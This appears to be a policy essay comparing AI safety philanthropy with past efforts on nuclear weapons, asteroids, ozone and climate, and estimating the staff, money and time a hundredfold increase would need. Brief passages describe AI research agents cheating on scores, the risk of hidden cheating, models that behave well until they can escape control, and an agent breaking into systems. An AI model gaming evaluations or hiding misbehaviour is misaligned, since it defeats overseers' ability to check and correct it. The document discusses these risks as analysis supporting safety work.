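### Nuclear weapons

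Governments had built the nuclear weapons, and the scientists wanted them to show restraint. The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for the first conference if the scientists held it in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia town where he had a lodge. They met there in 1957, and the Pugwash conferences became one of the few places where Soviet and Western scientists could talk informally about disarmament.

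Eaton soon became a liability. He was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize and kept wanting to speak at the conferences. The scientists eventually dropped him and then struggled for money, according to Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019). In 1963 the American branch wanted $50,000 a year (a little over $400,000 in 2019 money), but it took in $21,000 in 1964.

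That year's small budget followed the movement's best-known success, the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Karnofsky thinks Pugwash has a strong claim to have influenced the treaty, because people closely involved in the negotiations said it did. An account on the Nobel Prize website, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, credits the conferences more modestly with "useful background roles". The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout also pushed leaders towards a deal. The ban reduced fallout but didn't end the arms race, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

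Foundations had a clearer effect in 1991. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes how in the 1980s it began funding research on avoiding a Soviet–American nuclear war, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for related work. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, leaving it uncertain who would control some 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending American defence money on securing them. Many in Congress saw this as foreign aid, and the two withdrew the plan in mid-November.

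According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar together with the Harvard researcher Ashton Carter on 19 November. Carter's Carnegie-funded study had explained how Soviet controls could break down. Senate staff started drafting a new bill that day. Two days later Carter briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and before the end of the month the Senate approved the bill by 86 votes to 8. By 2009 the programme had helped eliminate more than 7,500 warheads and 32 nuclear submarines.

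The foundations didn't give Nunn the idea. He had worried about Soviet weapons for some time, his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme, and Soviet experts had come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. This conclusion rests largely on the memories of participants and on foundations' own reports. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that evidence of foundations' success in spreading their ideas about nuclear policy is often fragmentary. Still, the sequence of events is persuasive evidence that the foundations' work sped up the law. They had paid for years of research before anyone needed it, so Carter had a detailed plan ready when Congress had only days left to act. Carter and another Carnegie grantee, William Perry, later helped run the programme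 from the Pentagon.

The US government never took over the funding of its own critics on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private giving in the field at about $47 million a year. The US government was spending $63.4 billion a year, about 1,350 times as much, mostly to maintain and modernise its weapons. By that count, the MacArthur Foundation supplied roughly a third of the private money. Joan Rohlfing of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative cites the foundation's own estimate that it provided 45% of the funding for civil society groups.

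The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its strategy in late 2020, decided to leave the nuclear field, and ended its last nuclear programme in 2024. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), nearly half of the ten core organisations it had supported found some replacement funding, but most were worried about whether they could continue as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. The evaluation also found that the field had not built public support for its policies, so it had little other support when its largest donor left.

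### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. A few astronomers were already looking for asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. At the request of Congress, NASA held a workshop on how to find them faster, and Morrison edited its report (Morrison, 1992). The workshop proposed a "Spaceguard Survey" with six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10–15 million a year to run. NASA didn't build them. Morrison later told a congressional committee that almost nobody outside the committee had supported the idea at the time (*The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison, 2002).

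Fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. An impact by one of these would have global consequences. *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, explains that NASA adapted old, little-used telescopes instead of building a network of six new ones. NASA reached the target at the end of 2010, about two years late, after spending around $4 million a year. The total was roughly what the six new telescopes would have cost.

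In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that for five years NASA spent less on the search than on travel for its headquarters staff. The planetary defence budget then rose from $3.7 million in 2009 to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019.

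The danger from asteroids hadn't changed, but Dreier argues that the money to search for them came because NASA needed to find a suitable target for a mission. The Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and later to move a small one into orbit around the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* instead stresses the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The explosion drew attention, but the White House had already settled the request that doubled the budget for 2014.

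Local politics helped too. Congress began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a mission to knock an asteroid off course, before NASA formally asked for it. Dreier suspects Congress did this because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART needed a new project. The whole programme's budget grew 42-fold between 2009 and 2019, but DART took $98 million of the 2019 budget. Excluding DART, funding grew about 16-fold and went mainly to searching for asteroids.

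DART hit an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. But no similar spacecraft is ready to launch in an emergency, and astronomers have yet to find about 15,000 of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide, or about 60% of them, according to Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026). NASA is still building the space telescope that should find most of the rest. The telescope will need 10 to 12 years of operation to meet the target set in 2005, according to the NASA inspector general's audit, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). If it launches in 2028, NASA will meet that target about two decades late.

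Private donors couldn't fill this gap. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a charity co-founded by two astronauts, announced plans for its own asteroid-hunting telescope, costing about $450 million. It raised far too little and abandoned the project. Public funding is larger but insecure. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget, which includes planetary defence, by 46% for 2027. In January, Congress had rejected almost all of a similar cut.

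### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Rowland's existing grant from the US Atomic Energy Commission paid for the work. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, petitioned for a ban on CFC sprays that autumn. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the government banned most of them.

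Producers resisted further limits. DuPont, the largest, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were dangerous, and then argued for a decade that the evidence fell short. It first supported international limits in 1986. By then, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and campaigners had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency to make it act. DuPont expected stricter rules at home and wanted its European competitors to face them too. It could also hope to sell the substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

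Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s and to have experts review the evidence regularly. As the evidence strengthened, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

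The economics were unusually favourable. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the original protocol to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefit would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States was therefore a "privileged group" in Mancur Olson's sense.

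### Climate change

Governments were paying for climate research long before they tried to limit emissions. In 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and warned that the world could warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than at any time in human history. They urged governments to consider a treaty, and a small independent group of experts began advising on policy. Some governments, especially the US government, wanted a body they had more control over. In 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave in the United States, two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose members are governments.

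The panel gave scientists a permanent audience, and global investment in clean energy, including power grids and nuclear plants, reached about $2 trillion in 2024. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels that year were about 70% higher than in 1988. Most of the money added new sources of energy, while governments did much less to close the old ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets every country choose its own. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

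The effort to limit climate change has still achieved something. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from 3–3.5°C before the Paris Agreement to below 3°C, partly because solar power became much cheaper. But climate change also shows that a budget can grow a hundredfold while the danger grows too, which is a caution for anyone hoping to multiply spending on AI safety.

### How AI philanthropy compares

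In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff compare donors and organisations working on extreme AI risks mainly with the climate and animal welfare movements. Those movements treated their causes as social problems early on, so ordinary people could take part by protesting, voting or changing what they bought. The AI groups treated theirs as a technical problem for researchers, which left the public with little to do. Campos and Schiff think this deprived the field of a broad base of donors and the ability to threaten a company's reputation.

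The animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira held friendly talks with employees of companies such as Revlon while threatening the companies with hostile advertisements, and kept up the pressure until they changed their practices. AI safety groups have been much better at talking to companies than at threatening them. Campos and Schiff borrow an analogy in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. Such friendships in AI helped persuade the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction. CFC producers never admitted anything close to this about their own products. The friendships may also discourage donors from funding anything that would seriously annoy the AI companies.

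Part of the comparison is out of date, because AI safety groups have formed alliances with labour unions and child safety campaigners. The four histories suggest that a mass movement is neither necessary nor sufficient. Asteroid searches grew without one, and climate change has had one of the largest in the world.

Campos and Schiff mention nuclear safety only in passing, as another effort led by elites, but it may be the closest match. Some of the people who warned about the bomb had built it, just as people worried about AI helped found leading AI companies. A few donors paid for most of the outside work, and experts moved between universities, foundations and government. Pugwash's break with Eaton is a useful precedent for AI watchdogs deciding whether to accept money from Anthropic's founders. The scientists protected their reputation and still influenced governments, but they spent years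 short of money.

### How far can the analogies go?

These four dangers are a biased sample, because people seldom write histories of warnings that every government ignored. Large institutions can also take up a warning that turns out to be wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that overpopulation would cause hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. American foundations were already funding population control, and governments and UN agencies took up the cause. India's government sterilised millions of people in 1976, many under coercion. Famine on the predicted scale never came, largely because farmers grew far more food. A movement that persuades governments to adopt its cause can do great harm if it has misjudged the danger or the remedy.

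Visible warnings helped in all four cases, but AI may not provide such clear ones. The ozone hole came back every spring, and any competent team could measure it. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the company can call this a fault and claim to have fixed it, and outsiders may be unable to check. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would give no warning. The asteroid budget shows that even a vivid warning may not bring money unless an agency already has another use for the money.

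Cheap substitutes probably explain most of the difference between ozone and climate. Both had strong science, active campaigners and a UN process, but companies could replace CFCs at modest cost, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. AI is closer to fossil fuels, because DuPont could give up the 2% of its revenue that came from CFCs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell except AI. The nearest thing to a substitute would be an equally capable model that developers could show to be safe, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

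But regulation can help create substitutes. DuPont cut back its research on alternatives to CFCs when it expected no further rules, and expanded it once limits looked likely. If governments allowed only models that passed a demanding safety test, AI companies would have a similar reason to spend more on safety research. Another advantage is that there are few frontier AI companies, just as only a few firms made most of the world's CFCs. Some AI companies have already called for a coordinated slowdown, perhaps because, like DuPont when it came to support a treaty, they would rather accept limits that also bind their competitors.

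Speed is a harder problem. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries took nearly another decade to end almost all CFC production. On the same timetable, starting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, governments would sign an AI treaty in 2035 and finish carrying it out in about 2044. But AI agents improved a great deal between February and December 2026 alone.

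AI is valuable to armies as well as companies, and the nuclear powers' behaviour suggests how much restraint to expect at first. In 1963 they gave up the tests that were spreading fallout around the world but kept the underground tests they needed to develop new weapons. An early AI treaty could similarly ban a few alarming practices, such as letting AI control nuclear launches, without restricting the race to build more powerful models.

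## What would a hundredfold increase in effort require?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend well in a given time, which is limited by its people, organisations and equipment. Donors' giving to AI safety has grown about two-hundredfold since 2017, from roughly $9 million a year. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to well over $100 billion a year. Small non-profits could absorb only a fraction of that. Most of it would have to go into computing power and large contracts, and governments would have to do most of the buying.

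### Too few people to give the money away

The $9 million estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient Giving sped up by making larger grants and dropping some of its review steps. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It says a lack of staff time is still the main thing stopping it from doing more.

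Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including managers and advisers. While working at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw promising proposals turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to examine them. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, as was 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient.

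But other funders have the same problem. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt short of time, but also wanted to give the chosen applicants far more money than the fund had.

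A funder short of staff could give more to groups it already trusts, as Coefficient has done with Redwood Research and Epoch AI. But good groups can't always grow quickly, and some look for other funders to avoid depending on one. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, wrote that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Grantmakers therefore spend much of their time thinking up projects and finding people to run them, which takes longer than reading applications.

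### Looking for founders

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began a public search for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It is sending out talent scouts and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. *Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and that until recently AI had nothing similar. The plan is limited, however, because aviation authorities get their power to ground aircraft from the law, and a founder with a grant can't create that power.

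Resolution is the largest test so far of whether a new organisation can absorb a lot of money quickly. It is a non-profit, led by Geoffrey Irving, that researches alignment, meaning how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), it started in June and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient in July. That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to the whole field in 2024.

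Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that only $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million, about a third, depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. This is a sensible way to fund a new group, because the donor doesn't have to guess how fast it can grow. Resolution plans to pay well above the usual rates at universities and non-profits, though it won't match the equity that frontier AI companies offer. It is too early to know whether the research will be good.

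A reader of Ransohoff's essay on the coming wave of AI philanthropy objected that funders are overlooking existing organisations. The reader pointed out that the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, and that $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000. The objection is strong for food banks but much weaker for alignment research, which few of those charities could do. It is partly right for pandemics, since clinics and local health departments could use money for protective equipment immediately.

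### How many people would it take?

Suppose 75 people handle $1 billion a year, or about $13 million each. This fits Hazell's wider count and forecast for 2026. At the same ratio, $100 billion would take 7,500 people. If the starting point is instead the $1.85 billion that all the listed donors expect to give, the target rises to $185 billion, but the staff would still have to grow from 75 to 7,500.

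The ratio of staff to spending depends on what the money buys. A grantmaker may need weeks to investigate a $500,000 grant, while a small team can negotiate a billion-dollar order for vaccines.

| Way of spending | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants today | 75 | 7,500 |
| Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme | 9 | 900 |
| NASA in 1966, in today's money | 600 | 60,000 |
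| $15bn in grants and $85bn in contracts at Warp Speed's ratio | 19 | 1,900 |

The Warp Speed figure is too low because it includes only the roughly 90 leaders who oversaw about the first $10 billion, and leaves out the Army contracting officers and health officials who did much of the detailed work. The NASA figure is too high because many of its 36,000 employees were engineers who did research themselves. Even the lowest figure applies only if somebody knows what to order.

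Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) says that grants are slow and restrictive, and cover a project's costs regardless of how valuable the result is. Funders also play "funder chicken", each holding back in the hope that another will pay. A contract or prize can pay for results instead, but the buyer must be able to describe the result. That is easy for masks and fairly easy for vaccines, but nobody can yet write a specification for a safe superintelligent AI.

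Biosecurity could grow much more easily than AI safety. Most of the pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley list are things a government can buy. Coefficient had given $150 million for biosecurity by September, and a hundred times that would be $15 billion, only half of what those measures would cost each year.

### Researchers, managers and chips

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, roughly 600 of them on technical research, though this rough count misses many academics and company staff. A hundredfold increase would mean 110,000 people, including 60,000 technical researchers. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take 24 years.

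Training can go faster, but it needs experienced people to do it. If every experienced researcher trained three newcomers at a time, and training took two years, the field could quadruple every two years. A hundredfold increase would still take nearly seven years, even if nobody left. Fellowships expect more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, but most are junior, and organisations already struggle to find people to supervise them.

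Managers would be scarcer still. With one manager for every ten researchers, 60,000 researchers would need 6,000 managers, ten times the number of technical researchers the field had in 2025. Existing organisations average about ten people each, so the field would need some 11,000 organisations if they stayed that size. If organisations had 1,000 people each, the field would need only 110 of them and far fewer founders, but their leaders would need experience running a large organisation, which most AI safety researchers don't have.

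Computing costs reduce the number of researchers a budget can support. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, $100 billion pays for 200,000 of them. If each also uses $4.5 million worth of computing power, it pays for 20,000. The $90 billion for computing would be about four times what Anthropic spends on computing at its second-quarter rate, so some of it might go unspent until more chips and power stations were built. Safety researchers would also compete with AI companies for the same chips, which would make safety research more expensive but might slow the AI race a little.

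Public bodies would need people who can judge and oversee all this work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from its £27 million Alignment Project. These grants can't average more than £450,000. Spending $100 billion a year in grants of that size would mean making about 170,000 of them annually. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the project, which is about a fifth of its money. A much larger programme would need public money, if only so that officials who fund research on OpenAI's models don't depend on the company for their budget.

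### What past surges show

The American government's first grant for research on a nuclear chain reaction, in 1940, was $6,000. By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The project employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction and factory workers. About 4% of the money went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, while most went to building and running the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium. Companies such as DuPont supplied the managers.

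The physicists could use so much money because they knew what they needed. Alignment researchers disagree about which methods would work on AI much smarter than people, so they have no equivalent factory to build. A data centre comes closest, but people can just as easily use it to train a more dangerous model.

The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it is to stop a large programme. The United States began it because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences.

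NASA's budget grew eightfold in five years, from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966. NASA spent 80–90% of its money on contracts, and its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. An aircraft industry already existed to supply these workers. Congress started cutting the budget before anyone had walked on the Moon, and by 1975 it had fallen by about two-thirds in real terms.

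Universities had a similar experience on a smaller scale when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The universities built laboratories and hired young scientists, who then applied for their own grants just as the budget stopped growing. The success rate for applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had disrupted the market for researchers and left young scientists with the same poor career prospects as before. A hundredfold increase amounts to more than six successive doublings.

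Operation Warp Speed was faster. Regulators authorised the first vaccine seven months after the programme began, although the programme had only ordered doses in advance from its maker, Pfizer, and had not funded its development. Drug companies already had laboratories and factories, scientists had spent decades on the underlying research, and a clinical trial could show within months whether a vaccine worked. AI safety has some capable organisations, but no trial that would show whether a superintelligent model is safe before anyone builds one.

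Extra money can also raise researchers' pay without producing much more research. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that American government R&D spending significantly raised scientists' wages, because the supply of scientists responds slowly. Standard estimates of what the spending achieved could therefore be 30–50% too high. If a safety budget grew tenfold and pay tripled, the field could employ only about three times as many people.

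Higher pay is more useful in AI safety than Goolsbee's result suggests, because the field is small and can recruit from a much larger AI industry. A researcher who leaves a team that makes models more powerful also slows that team a little. But if Resolution outbids a university or the AI Security Institute for a researcher who already works on safety, most of the extra pay achieves nothing.

### Could AI do the research?

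AI may be the only way to get a hundred times as much research within a few years. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how well AI agents can fix known faults in other models. The work, done largely at Anthropic, covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and following prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

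For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. They could see one another's results and had up to 48 hours. A separate program scored each method on several safety tests and rejected any that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. One of the safety tests was hidden from the agents, and on all ten faults their top method improved the model's score on it too.

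The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each would cost about $130, excluding the cost of the chips that trained the small models. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

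The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Yet 30 further runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

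All this work had a score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such score, and that people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Researchers might not be able to tell whether most of their field's results were right. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Reviewing a hundred times as many such cases would be manageable. Undetected cheating is a bigger problem, especially if a future model is trying to hide it.

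AI models are less reliable at judging research proposals that no one has tried yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of written proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than chance.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models couldn't search the web. That may understate both. Still, other tests point the same way:

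- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents propose and rank 415 experiments. Model reviewers judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but there was no clear evidence that following an agent's ranking beat running whichever experiment it had written down first.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. In blind reviews of a sample, experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind on their chances of success.

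AI may therefore multiply researchers sooner than it multiplies grantmakers. The people in TASTE weren't very consistent either. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. If experienced researchers disagree that much, 7,500 newly hired grantmakers would often disagree too, so some of the current shortage is a shortage of reliable judgement.

If AI did 90% of the work on a project at a hundredth of the cost and people did the other 10%, the project would cost about 11% of what it did before, so the same budget would buy about nine times as much research. Producing a hundred times as much would still take ten times as much human work. For the present staff to produce that much, AI would have to do 99% of the work, including most of the checking.

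### Four tenfold steps

Growth from $10 million to $100 billion a year takes four tenfold steps, and donors have already paid for two of them.

| Yearly spending | Main funders | Institutions | Legal authority | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m to $100m (by 2024) | A few donors | Small non-profits and university groups | None | One donor sets the agenda |
| $100m to $1bn (by 2026) | Larger donors | New institutes such as Resolution | None, but companies control access to models | Hasty grants and higher pay for the same people |
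| $1bn to $10bn | New AI fortunes and governments | Several large funders, and public institutes with their own research budgets | A yearly public budget and a legal right to test models | Dependence on AI companies |
| $10bn to $100bn | Taxpayers, or a levy on AI companies | A public agency that buys research, and a separate auditor | Long-term funding, and power to place early orders and reserve computing power | Boom and bust, or faster development of dangerous AI |

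New AI fortunes could pay for much of the third step if their owners keep their promises. But a contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich Americans gave away only about 1% or 1.5% of it a year, while some forecasts for AI assume 10%. Charities working on climate change spend about $10 billion a year, according to Manifund, so AI safety would be one of the larger causes in philanthropy if it reached the same level.

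At $10 billion, who controls the money would matter more. If Coefficient still supplied half, one of its mistakes could waste billions, and the advocacy groups might become even more alike than Leicht found them. Separate funders with their own reviewers would be less likely to make the same mistakes. Governments could give their AI institutes research budgets, as Britain has begun to do, and require companies to let those institutes test their models. Grants like Resolution's, with part of the money tied to hiring, would help prevent a rush to spend.

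The fourth step needs legislation. A programme of $100 billion a year would cost about 0.3% of American GDP, roughly twice the present budget of the National Institutes of Health. No American agency is ready to run it, and the government's AI testing centre, with $10 million a year, would be a poor place to start. Congress would have to create a purchasing agency with its own engineers and promise it funding for several years, so that researchers don't face the sudden stop that young biologists did after 2003. The Defense Production Act already lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, which might help the agency get chips.

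A well-funded agency with a vague goal could easily do harm. Companies would relabel their ordinary research as safety work, and politicians would fight for data centres in their districts. The agency might also decide that it has to build the most powerful models itself to study them. Congress could require an independent auditor to publish what the money has achieved, and could set out in advance what evidence would end the programme, a rule the Manhattan Project lacked.

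The timetable is a harder problem than the budget. Coefficient has a team planning for AI that transforms society within a few years, but even a field that doubled every year would take nearly seven years to grow a hundredfold. It would be easier to redirect computing power that AI companies already own. Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research computing from 6% to a third would increase that share only five- or sixfold, but the company could do it without waiting for new chips or for thousands of new researchers to be trained.
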